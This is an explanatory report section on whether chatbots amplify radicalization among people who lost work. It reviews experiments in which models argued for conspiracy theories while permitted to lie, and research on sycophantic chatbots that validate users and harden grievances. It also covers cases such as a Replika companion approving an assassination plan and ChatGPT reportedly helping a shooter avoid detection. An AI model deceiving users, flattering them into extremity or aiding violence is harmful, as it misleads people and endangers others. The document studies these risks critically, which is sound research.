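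AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) notes that an accurate claim can still mislead by leaving things out. Extremist stories often mislead this way. For example, a true report of a crime by an immigrant, repeated without the overall crime rate, can support a false conclusion about immigrants.

### Conspiracy theories, down and up

Conspiracy theories are closer to extremism than a dispute about taxes is, because they blame a grievance on a secret group. Some psychologists think people hold these theories to meet needs such as certainty and control, which resembles Hogg's explanation of why uncertain people join strict groups. If those needs were the only reason people held the theories, facts should do little to change their minds.

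*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it, then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to refute that evidence in the treatment group and discussed a neutral topic in the control group. Belief on a 100-point scale fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group in the first study and 12.3 points more in the second. The effect in the first study had not faded when the researchers contacted participants again ten days and two months later.

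The conversations reduced belief in fraud in the 2020 presidential election and in conspiracies about COVID-19. They also reduced belief among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world, though only by about 6 points on average. Over a quarter of the treatment group ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2% of the control group.

Later trials have largely confirmed the effect, and it does not seem to come from people knowing that they are talking with a machine. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the dialogues also worked on people who thought the AI was human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots succeed despite people seeing them as AI. Costello, Rabb and colleagues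 (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, have applied the method to theories that are still developing.

AI can also make people believe conspiracy theories. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. They used no control group because earlier experiments had found that neutral conversations barely change such beliefs. The table gives the average change in belief on a 100-point scale. The models had permission to lie in every row except the third.

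| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, the models raised belief about as readily as they lowered it. OpenAI's standard safeguards for GPT-4o made almost no difference. An instruction to be accurate reduced the effect of arguing for a theory by about two-thirds, partly because the model sometimes argued against the theory instead. The remaining effect came from true but selective information. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, usually argued against the theory even when told to argue for it, and belief fell by 14 points. Newer models may behave differently, but GPT-5.2's results suggest that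 developers can build a model that is hard to use in this way.

On other measures, the AI was more persuasive when it argued against a false theory than when it argued for one. Among people who talked with the unrestricted GPT-4o, 16% moved at least 40 points when it argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. Participants also wrote mock social media posts and said whether they would share them. Conversations against a theory cut the share of people willing to post in its favor by 24 percentage points. Conversations for a theory raised that share by less than 9 points with any model, and the increase could be due to chance.

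After the researchers told participants that they had been misled and had the model correct its false claims, belief fell to slightly below where it had started. One man's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behavior rose from 49% to 99%, then fell to 10% after the correction. Such large changes in both directions suggest that he never held the belief firmly. But outside an experiment, people who hear a false story from a chatbot may never hear the correction.

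People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while people who used it often were harder to persuade. Political views and age made no reliable difference. None of these experiments was designed to compare people who had lost work with people who hadn't, a gap discussed in "Whether job loss and AI influence multiply each other".

### When nobody pays people to talk about politics

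In nearly all these studies, researchers chose the topic and paid people to discuss it. Participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues could stop after two turns and still be paid, yet they stayed for seven on average, so the conversations held their interest. But few people start such conversations on their own.

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. They had four weeks to get used to it before the eight-week experiment began. In one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

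Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the issue had been on a ballot, the researchers estimate that hidden persuasion would have shifted about 1% of votes and the open conversation 21%. The 1% shift could be due to chance.

Hidden persuasion often failed to reach people. The researchers chose basic income as the topic because it relates to jobs, money and AI. When few conversations touched on it, they added features to the site that encouraged talk about the economy, but 40% of the hidden-persuasion group still never saw a mention of basic income. Participants with more natural openings to discuss it had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few, but their opinions moved no further. Even this restrained approach was bad for the chatbot's owner, because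 people in the hidden-persuasion group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

Part of the tenfold gap comes from timing. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas participants in the hidden persuasion group might have last seen an argument weeks before. Among those who had an opening for hidden persuasion in the day before the final survey, its effect was three times as large as in the whole group, but still less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

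The finding is good evidence against the fear that a company could quietly change the views of millions of users. It is weaker evidence about someone who raises a grievance himself, as Varga's imagined graduate does. He gives the chatbot an opening that the hidden persuader lacked, and it may agree with him more readily than argue, because chatbots tend to flatter their users. This tendency is called sycophancy (see "AI in extremist recruitment and in private chatbot use"). Political conversations are a small part of chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which politics, policy and social issues accounted for about 6% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026. They think the people who start such conversations tend to have the most settled opinions.

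### Changing a mind and getting someone to act

Most persuasion studies measure questionnaire answers, but the claim about radicalization concerns actions such as joining a group or attacking someone. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured whether people signed petitions. They had 14,779 British adults talk with AI models about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. People who talked about the petition were more likely to sign it than those who had a neutral conversation, by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 points in the second.

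The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the versions the researchers tested, the correlation between the two effects was .05 in the first study and .18 in the second. With only 15 versions in one study and 8 in the other, the researchers could have missed a moderate relationship. Still, the instruction to supply facts was one of the best at changing opinions and the worst of eight at getting signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it.

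This pattern resembles McCauley and Moskalenko's distinction between radical opinion and radical action. If the pattern holds for extremist causes, a chatbot could help a group more by getting existing sympathizers to act than by converting strangers.

Signing a petition is still very far from violence, since it is legal, takes about a minute and carries almost no risk. In the first study, Hackenburg and colleagues also let people raise money for the petition's sponsor by clicking up to 100 times. The AI conversation added only about two clicks, and this effect disappeared when they left out the child poverty petition. The effect of a seven-minute conversation may therefore shrink quickly once an action takes some effort.

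### AI agents that radicalize each other

*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, September 2026) measures support for violence directly, but in language models rather than people. One copy of a model played a character based on the age, religion, politics and other traits of a respondent to a large American survey. Another copy tried to make the character's beliefs more extreme over 30 turns. The researchers repeated this with 3,309 characters and questioned each one every five turns.

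The characters came to rate the belief as more important, offered more money and time for it, and became more accepting of violent protest and war on its behalf. The effects were larger when the influencer built on a belief the character already considered important than when it pushed a new one. If this applied to people, it would be an important finding about recruitment, because it fits the evidence that hardship pushes people further into identities they already hold.

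Seckin and colleagues state that their study is not meant to measure how vulnerable people are. A character has no job, family or freedom to lose by agreeing to a war, and a language model tends to continue a conversation in the direction it is already going. The answers are also hard to take literally, because the characters became more willing to go to war even when the beliefs being pushed came from a list of unimportant ones, which included the idea that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. Changing the wording of the question about war changed the results, and some characters replied that they were a neutral AI with no time or money to give.

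The researchers are most concerned about AI agents that act for people. For example, someone might manipulate a user's personal agent into handing over private information or spending the user's money.

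## AI in extremist recruitment and in private chatbot use

Outside the laboratory, AI can reach an economically displaced person in two ways. An extremist group can use it to make propaganda or find recruits, or a lonely or aggrieved person can talk to an ordinary chatbot that agrees with them, without any recruiter involved. Extremist groups' use of AI for propaganda is well documented, but there is hardly any evidence of it winning people over. The evidence on chatbots that agree with their users consists of good experiments on milder subjects than extremism and a few frightening cases that are hard to interpret.

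### What extremist groups do with AI

Extremists mostly use AI to produce and translate material. *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds* (Kunst, Obaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes Islamic State news bulletins read by AI-generated presenters, and workshops in which al-Qaeda affiliates teach supporters to use language models. AI also lets groups translate propaganda into languages none of their members speak. People on the far right circulate AI-made antisemitic images and faked videos.

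Neves and Klein (2026), in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, found more organized use. Sovereign citizens, who believe that ordinary law does not bind them, share the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions and promote a chatbot that gives them legal advice. It is one of the few documented chatbots serving an extremist movement. Its users already hold these beliefs, and Neves and Klein worry that bad advice will bring them into conflict with the courts and deepen their sense of grievance.

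Some people also use chatbots to prepare attacks. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), a study by ICCT, a counter-terrorism research center in The Hague, counts at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. The study covers planning, so it can't show how the plotters came to want an attack.

The evidence is much thinner for synthetic personas that befriend a target. Automated accounts on the messaging app Telegram spread propaganda for Islamic State and neo-fascist networks, but they are used for broadcasting, and Kunst and colleagues say they rely on AI to varying degrees. In September 2025, FBI director Kash Patel told a Senate committee that people in nihilistic online communities were releasing chatbots because they worked faster than humans. Allen (2025), in *You Talkin’ to Me?*, advises caution about this claim because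 no public information exists on such investigations and it is unclear whom Patel was counting.

Gangs that run romance scams use language models to build trust with their victims, who often rate the AI as more trustworthy and empathetic than human scammers. Kunst and colleagues think extremist recruiters could copy the method, but they know of no direct evidence that any have.

Neves and Klein judge that extremists still use AI with significantly less sophistication and on a significantly smaller scale than cybercriminals do. Their example of criminal use is a small group of relatively unskilled hackers who used Claude and ChatGPT to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government records. They expect the gap to narrow because some people are active in both groups and sell AI tools in extremist channels. Both work for Moonshot, which monitors online threats for governments and companies,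 and some of their figures on crime come from security vendors, so they and their sources benefit from concern about the problem.

The gap may also last for the more ambitious uses. Broekaert and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, cite the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that violent extremists usually adopt technology that is cheap, simple and available off the shelf. A translation tool fits that description, but a coordinated network of AI agents doesn't yet.

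### Recruiters and swarms that nobody has documented

Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism legislation for the British government, has warned of a "terrorist chatbot" built to draw people into extremism. *When AI Agents Recruit*, published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes hypothetical "agentic proselytisers" that would look for vulnerable people, contact them through invented identities and keep trying to persuade them.

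These warnings are right that a human recruiter can talk to only so many people at once and that AI could remove that limit. If recruiters' time is what now limits recruitment, automation could add many members, but if the limit is how few people trust these groups, automation would mostly produce more ignored messages.

The other projection is the swarm, a set of AI-run accounts that coordinate to make a fringe opinion look popular. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes the danger. The researchers told Live Science that a swarm could contain from hundreds of agents to a million, and that a handful might be enough in a local community group where many new members would look suspicious. Kunst and colleagues rely on swarms at several points but class them as a plausible forecast that nobody has sufficiently documented. Daniel Schroeder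 co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent support for the idea.

### What exposure to propaganda did before chatbots

Making propaganda easier to produce matters only if propaganda works. *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?* (Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd, 2022) pooled 53 studies from 2002 to 2020, before chatbots were in wide use.

In the four studies that were experiments, a single exposure to potentially radicalizing material raised support for violence by 0.08 standard deviations, and the margin of error included zero. An effect of that size would move someone from the middle of a group to about the 53rd percentile. Among people with aggressive personalities, the effect was 0.13 standard deviations.

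The other 49 studies were observational. Television viewing was essentially uncorrelated with radical attitudes (.01). Seeing radical content online had a correlation of .24 with those attitudes, and actively engaging with it had a correlation of .22. The correlations with involvement in violence were .23 for seeing the content and .28 for engaging with it.

The experiments and surveys probably differ because repeated exposure over months has effects that a single exposure doesn't, or because people who already sympathize with a cause look for its material. The surveys can't show which explanation is right because they mostly measured exposure and attitudes at the same time, and Wolfowicz and colleagues rate most of the studies as low in quality. The figures for violence are probably also inflated, for the same reason as those for unemployment and job loss in Wolfowicz's 2021 review.

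This baseline suggests that a larger supply of propaganda adds little by itself. The early experiment in which GPT-3's propaganda was no more convincing than the human original is consistent with this. Conversation may have more effect, since chatbots in the persuasion studies changed opinions more than written messages did.

### How an agreeable chatbot can harden a grievance

In private chatbot use, the influence comes from sycophancy. Developers train models partly on people's judgments of which answer is better, and people tend to prefer answers that support them, so the models learn to agree. Making a chatbot friendlier can make this worse. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, a 2026 study, measured this by adding a user's wrong belief to a question and checking whether the model switched to the user's answer.

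Suppose Varga's imagined graduate tells a chatbot one evening that companies no longer hire people like him. The chatbot agrees and gives examples, so he has more evidence, but all of it fits what he already thought. The next evening he starts from the stronger claim that companies are shutting people like him out on purpose, and the chatbot's reply is sympathetic again. A friend might have asked which companies he meant, or mentioned someone who had just been hired.

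*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) tested the evidence part of this story with a neutral puzzle, in which people tried to work out a hidden rule behind sets of numbers. An ordinary GPT chatbot had the same effect as one told to supply only examples that fitted the person's guess. After three rounds with the ordinary chatbot, people's confidence had risen by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The agreeable chatbots never showed people numbers that contradicted their guesses, but random examples of the true rule did. UNU's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical model in which even a perfectly rational person can spiral into a false belief this way, though a model can't show how often this happens to real people.

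Two sets of experiments deal more closely with grievances. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people and four language models. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, the topics were gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. People who talked with a chatbot told to validate them ended up with more extreme opinions and more certainty than the comparison groups. They also rated themselves higher on traits such as intelligence and empathy. People found chatbots told to disagree with them less enjoyable and were less willing to use them again.

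Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested 11 models for sycophancy on 11,587 prompts in which people asked for advice or described something they had done or planned to do. On average, the models endorsed the person's actions 49% more often than human respondents did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In every one, the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

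They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who got the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than those who got the other one, and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the experiments with written scenarios, where people imagined being the one at fault (43% to 62% more in the right, and 21% to 28% less willing to make amends). It made no significant difference whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, or whether people believed a human had written it. People trusted the sycophantic version more and were more willing to use it again, which gives companies little commercial reason to remove the sycophancy.

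Feeling more certain that one was right and caring less about mending a quarrel are plausible steps toward holding a grievance. But the participants' quarrels were with partners or friends, their conversations with the models lasted minutes, and the researchers measured intentions immediately afterwards. The models dated from 2025 or earlier. None of the experiments measured hostility to a group or support for violence.

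There is less evidence on what months of such conversation do. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that an agreeable chatbot makes other people seem like harder work over time. If so, a lonely user might gradually lose the friends who would have disagreed with him. In a four-week randomized trial by Fang and colleagues, summarized in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), the kind of chatbot use researchers assigned had no significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but loneliness may be why they used it more.

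### What the case records prove

The best-known case predates ChatGPT. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He said he wanted revenge for a 1919 massacre of Indians by British colonial forces. In the weeks before, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with "Sarai", a companion he had created on the app Replika and treated as his girlfriend. When he wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, the chatbot replied that this was "very wise", and it later told him he would succeed. He was convicted of treason.

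ICCT's *The Radicalization (and Counter-radicalization) Potential of Artificial Intelligence* says that AI played a "pivotal role" in the case. The messages it quotes show only that Chail brought up the plan and the chatbot approved it. Approval may have kept him going when he had doubts, but the messages can't show what he would have done without it. Allen also describes a delusion in which Chail was a Sith lord from *Star Wars* and Sarai was an angel, so illness may explain much of what he did.

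In December 2025, Allen counted only one other chatbot case with a possible political side. A 17-year-old in France, accused of using ChatGPT to prepare a jihadist attack that police prevented, claimed the chatbot had partly radicalized him. He may be right, but an accused person has a reason to share the blame. Allen also discusses two fatal cases, one in which a Connecticut man killed his mother and another in which police shot a man wielding a knife. Both men had paranoid or delusional beliefs involving a chatbot, and neither belonged to an extremist cause.

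Varga (2026), in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, discusses five more attacks or attempted attacks from 2025 and 2026, including a car bombing in Las Vegas, the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs and a stabbing at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. He argues that a chatbot can act as an environment that shapes grievances, even when no extremist directs it. He acknowledges, however, that several of the five cases show AI mainly as a planning aid, and that together they do not prove a single causal pathway. As in his earlier essay, he recommends a remedy that resembles his company's product.

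He thinks the best fit is the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, where an attacker killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI had shut down her account eight months earlier for discussing gun violence, and she opened another. Lawsuits allege that ChatGPT built a profile of her over months and acted as her confidante. In December 2026, AP's *ChatGPT helped Canada school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* reported that chat logs in a new court filing show the chatbot repeatedly engaging with her fantasies of mass violence and helping her avoid detection. If the logs are accurate, the chatbot did harm by aiding someone who already intended violence. However, one side in a lawsuit selected the logs, and fantasies of mass killing need not involve a political cause.

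As more people use chatbots, chatbot records will also turn up in more attack investigations, whether or not chatbots contribute to the attacks. If 60% of teenagers used a chatbot, for example, about 60% of teenage attackers would have used one even if it had no effect on them. To show that chatbots raise the risk, researchers would have to find that attackers used them more than similar people who did not attack, or used them differently, and nobody has made that comparison.

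The cases also provide little evidence about displacement. The attackers in Pirkkala and in Tira, Israel, were 16, and the French suspect was 17, so they were too young to have lost an established job. The Las Vegas attacker was a decorated soldier.

### The four stages of Kunst and colleagues' framework

Kunst and colleagues have made the most careful attempt to join these pieces into one process. Their four-stage framework combines theories such as Hogg's and Kruglanski's with research on social media and AI. People can leave, or move back and forth, at any stage. The table summarizes which parts of the first three stages have supporting evidence and which Kunst and colleagues infer.

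| Stage | What AI is supposed to do | Steps with data behind them | Steps that are inferred or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Bring extreme material to people who may not be looking for it | Threatening content attracts attention, and repetition makes claims seem truer; feeds show people more of what holds their attention; extremists make propaganda with AI | That feeds push ordinary users toward extremes (disputed); that deprived people are more susceptible online; that swarms fake popularity |
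| Reinforcement | Surround the person with agreement | Like-minded people cluster online; voting systems can lift the most inflammatory posts; chatbots can persuade | That algorithms matter more than users' own choices; that people seeking significance are more susceptible online; that swarms create a false consensus |
| Group integration | Supply companions and a group to belong to | Like-minded groups become more extreme; chatbots affirm their users | That people bond with a chatbot as they do with a group; that its approval leads to violence |
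| Violent action | Little directly; a trigger such as a personal crisis or a call to act turns readiness into violence | Offline tests of some triggers | That the same triggers work on people radicalized online |

Much of the evidence for the first two stages concerns recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see on social media and are much older than generative AI. This evidence is mixed. An early study of YouTube found that its recommendations led from milder channels to more extreme ones. YouTube changed its system around 2019, and a later study, which used automated accounts to separate the algorithm's influence from viewers' preferences, found that on average the recommendations did not radicalize people and moderated some of them. On Facebook and Instagram, replacing the algorithm with a chronological feed for three months did not significantly reduce political polarization.

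Kunst and colleagues reply that violent extremists are rare outliers, so a study of average users would miss an algorithm that finds and isolates a few vulnerable people. This is a fair point about the limits of those studies, but it is not evidence that such isolation happens.

For the reinforcement stage, they cite an internal Facebook analysis from 2016, which found that 64% of people who joined extremist groups had followed one of the company's recommendations. They acknowledge that some of those people might have found the groups by searching. The figure therefore doesn't show how many fewer people would have joined without the recommendations.

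The third stage introduces "synthetic sociality", the idea that AI agents may soon supply the belonging and certainty that people used to get from human groups. Kunst and colleagues suggest that a user might identify so closely with a chatbot that he acts on its behalf, and Chail is their main example. But the identity studies they draw on dealt with human groups, and they describe the evidence that a chatbot's approval leads toward violence over longer periods as mostly anecdotal.

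Relative deprivation, one of the inferred steps in the first stage, matters particularly for displaced workers. It is a well-supported risk factor offline, but Kunst and colleagues call its direct role in AI radicalization a conjecture. Co-author Milan Obaidi told the University of Copenhagen that AI does not create radicalization "out of the blue" and mainly affects people already at risk. He is in effect claiming that AI and vulnerability interact, which Kunst and colleagues propose but have not measured.

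### Reasons for doubt

Recruitment has usually depended on people who know and trust one another, as it did in the German clubs that helped the Nazi party grow. A chatbot can offer attention at any hour, but it can't lend someone a car, go with him to a meeting or despise him for backing out, all of which can move a person from opinion to action.

One weakness of the argument is that chatbot conversations are also one-to-one and can feel intimate. Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026), in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, cite earlier work by their own organization, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, in which one-to-one contact mattered more than exposure to violent propaganda. On that view, a companion app is more dangerous than a propaganda video. But an agreeable companion offers no group to join and no enemy of its own. If it supplies the belonging that Hogg and Kruglanski describe,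 some lonely people may stop looking for a group. They would drop out of the chain at the third link, much as Marienthal's unemployed did, though nobody has tested this with chatbot users.

Chatbots can also challenge extremist views. Dukić and colleagues gave ten of them scripted messages containing antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants, at three levels of seriousness, and collected about 1,800 replies. More than half of the mainstream models clearly challenged or redirected the user, and about one in 30 replies from mainstream models was high-risk. Arya, the chatbot of Gab, a social network popular with the far right, gave 162 high-risk replies out of 180. This large difference suggests that a chatbot's design affects its replies more than the user's messages do.

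In the mainstream results, companion apps were riskier than general-purpose chatbots, and the average risk score rose from 1.6 to 2.1 on a five-point scale as conversations went on. High-risk replies endorsed a conspiracy theory more often than they encouraged violence, and such endorsements could influence whom a displaced worker blames. Claude was the only model that consistently calmed conversations down while also recognizing signs of radicalization.

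The UK's AI Security Institute funded that study. The messages came from researchers, so the study measures chatbots' replies, not their effects on the people who read them. *Lone-Actor Terrorism In The Age Of Relational Machines* has the same limit. It tested three kinds of companion on one adult-oriented platform with seven extremist characters, and 28% of the interactions reached explicit violence without the companion discouraging it. If each pairing ran once, that would be about six conversations. The companions most often calmed the far-right and incel characters, and most encouraged the Islamists and the accelerationists, who want to hasten society's collapse.

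In trials, some people who believed conspiracy theories became less sure of them after a chatbot argued against those beliefs. But the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot that researchers provided. Someone with a grievance who uses chatbots in private can choose which one to talk to, and in experiments by Rathje and by Cheng, people preferred chatbots that agreed with them.

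## Whether job loss and AI influence multiply each other

Kunst and colleagues propose that AI has a larger effect on vulnerable people than on others. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the size of one cause's effect depends on another cause. Here, job loss would amplify AI influence, so that AI has a larger effect on displaced people, such as a laid-off worker who complains to an agreeable chatbot, than on everyone else. Job loss and AI could each make extremism more common without any amplification.

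### Adding and multiplying

In this invented example, a country has 2 million displaced people. Without displacement or AI influence, 10 in every million of them would turn to violent extremism, or 20 in total. Displacement alone doubles that risk, and AI influence alone raises it by half. The table shows the risk per million people if the two effects add and if they multiply.

| | Without AI influence | With AI influence | Extra risk from AI |
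|---|---|---|---|
| Secure job | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Displaced, if the effects add | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Displaced, if the effects multiply | 20 | 30 | 10 |

Among 2 million displaced people, adding gives 50 cases and multiplying gives 60, so the interaction accounts for 10.

The effects of job loss and AI influence multiply whenever they act at different stages of radicalization, even if losing a job does not make a person more susceptible to AI. If displacement doubles the number of people who come into contact with an extremist group, and AI makes those people 1.5 times as likely to act, the number who act triples. The effects would roughly add if they worked on different people, and their combined effect would be smaller than the sum if either one would have been enough to radicalize the same person.

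Whether job loss and AI influence appear to interact also depends on the scale used. In the table's last row, AI raises the risk by half among displaced people, just as it does among people in secure jobs, so a researcher who compares ratios would report no interaction. But AI causes twice as many extra cases per million among the displaced, and extra cases are the relevant measure for anyone worried about the number of attacks.

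The total is much lower if displacement or AI does not affect most people. Both might affect only people already in contact with an extremist group. If such people account for 5 of the original 20 cases, those 5 become 15, the other 15 stay the same, and the total is 30 instead of 60. The interaction then accounts for 2.5 cases. If AI could instead affect any displaced person but reaches only one in ten, the total is 42 and the interaction accounts for one case.

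### Who is easier for AI to persuade

The most direct evidence of amplification would be a persuasion experiment in which unemployed, insecure or lonely people changed their minds more than others did, but nobody seems to have reported one. Most existing persuasion experiments were designed to study other questions, and many collected no data on participants' work.

One study did record economic hardship. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italian adults talk with one of four chatbots once a week for four weeks about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety over mathematics. They recorded whether each person was an employee, self-employed, a gig worker or unemployed, where they placed themselves on a status ladder, and whether they had struggled to pay bills in the past year. People mostly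 kept their original opinions. Carrillo and colleagues associate being persuaded with trust in AI, agreeableness, extraversion and a liking for effortful thinking. None of these is a measure of hardship, and extraversion does not fit the usual picture of an isolated recruit.

The study is a weak test, however. Participants rated how far the conversation had changed their own views, and people who trust AI may give it more credit for such changes. Only 814 of the 2,545 people invited finished all four sessions, and people with serious money troubles may have been among those who dropped out. The topics also had little to do with job loss.

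*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* examines which participants in the Canadian and Polish election experiments changed their views most. The researchers used a causal forest, which repeatedly splits participants by their traits to find groups that reacted differently, and checked the pattern on participants they had held back. The traits included income and education but not employment or loneliness. Trust in AI mattered most in Canada, while age mattered most in Poland, where older people changed their views less. The Polish result would make young graduates easier to persuade than fifty-year-old machinists, but it is one result from an exploratory search.

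Trust in AI is the recurring trait, since it also predicted whose views changed in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, the views of people who had trusted the chatbot beforehand shifted by 0.060 standard deviations and those of the rest by 0.021, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

If AI's influence depends on trust, losing a job to AI could weaken that influence. Someone who thinks AI took her job has a good reason to distrust a chatbot. The young people who told Gallup that AI makes them angry may be less open to its arguments than people whose jobs it hasn't affected. Nobody has tested this, and a person can resent AI companies and still confide in their chatbots.

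### Who talks to chatbots most

AI could also harm displaced people more if they spent more time using it, even if each conversation affected everyone equally. The evidence on this is mixed, and most of it concerns loneliness or income rather than job loss.

The Americans who use AI most are generally not the worst off. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 27% of adult internet users had used AI in the past six months for a social, emotional or personal purpose, a broad category that includes entertainment. The share was 25% among people with no more than a high school education and 32% among those with postgraduate degrees. Among people who had used AI for these purposes, 28% of those with incomes under $50,000 used a chatbot daily, compared with 44% of those with incomes of $100,000 or more. Some of that gap probably comes from using chatbots at work, which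 unemployed people don't do.

Some of these people use AI for needs that a lost job leaves unmet. Among the 27%, 38% said they sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone, and 21% (about 6% of all adult internet users) had used it to explore their identity and sense of self-worth. Elon University breaks down use by age, education and income, so its figures don't show whether people who have lost work are more likely to be among these users.

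Loneliness seems to lead people to chatbots. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year, and those who felt less connected to others went on to use social chatbots more. It is less clear whether chatbots make people lonelier. More use predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but not on a broader and more stable measure of social connection.

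Other studies are similarly divided. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults by CESifo, an economic research network in Munich. The experiment found that talking to a chatbot may leave people feeling lonelier. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, though problematic use and the size of a person's social network were among the factors that did.

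Job loss could plausibly make people more open to AI influence. Brand and Burgard found that people who lost a job in mid-career took less part in social groups. People who feel disconnected turn to chatbots, and chatbots tend to agree with them. But the evidence for each step comes from different people in different countries, and no study has followed laid-off workers to see whether they go through this sequence.

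### Earlier technology in hard times

Researchers have properly tested amplification for an older technology. In *Liberation Technology*, Manacorda and Tesei (2019) examined whether mobile phones led to more protest in Africa between 1998 and 2012, when coverage spread quickly. They divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometers wide and compared squares in the same country that gained coverage at different speeds.

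Phone companies may build first in places that are prone to unrest for other reasons, such as growing cities. Manacorda and Tesei therefore used lightning as an instrument for phone coverage. Lightning damages phone equipment, so coverage spread more slowly where lightning was more frequent, and the frequency of lightning should have little to do with local politics. As a check, they confirmed that lightning did not predict protest in the years before phones arrived.

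When national economic growth fell by four percentage points, protests per person rose between 8% and 23% more in areas with full phone coverage than in areas with none. Coverage made no difference when the economy was doing well, and it had no average effect on protest over the whole period, which was mostly one of growth.

This pattern is amplification, and an average can hide it. A study of phones in Africa that ignored the economy would have found no effect. Similarly, Velez and colleagues found a small average effect over eight weeks in 2026, when unemployment was fairly low, but that doesn't rule out a larger effect in a severe downturn.

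However, there are good reasons not to apply the result to chatbots and extremism. Protest is often lawful, and the economic measure was national growth rather than individual job loss. The effects were stronger in countries that were not democracies and where the state had captured the traditional media. Most important, phones connect people with one another. Manacorda and Tesei found that when the share of fellow citizens who protested rose by 10 percentage points, each person's own probability of protesting rose by about 6.5 points, and phone owners seemed to respond more strongly to what others did. People might learn that their neighbors are protesting from an extremist group's chat channel, but not from a private conversation with a chatbot.

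Television and the internet may even reduce political participation, according to research Manacorda and Tesei cite, mostly from Western countries. Nobody seems to have tested whether broadband, social media or AI changes how economic shocks affect extremist recruitment.

### What limits recruitment

Direct evidence is lacking, so the best argument about amplification concerns what keeps extremist groups small. To gain members, a hypothetical group needs both willing listeners and recruiters with time to talk to them. In a given month it has 100 listeners and time for 100 conversations. If layoffs double the number of listeners, the group can still hold only 100 conversations. If AI doubles its capacity, it still has only 100 people to talk to. If both happen, it can hold 200 conversations, so all of the growth comes from the interaction.

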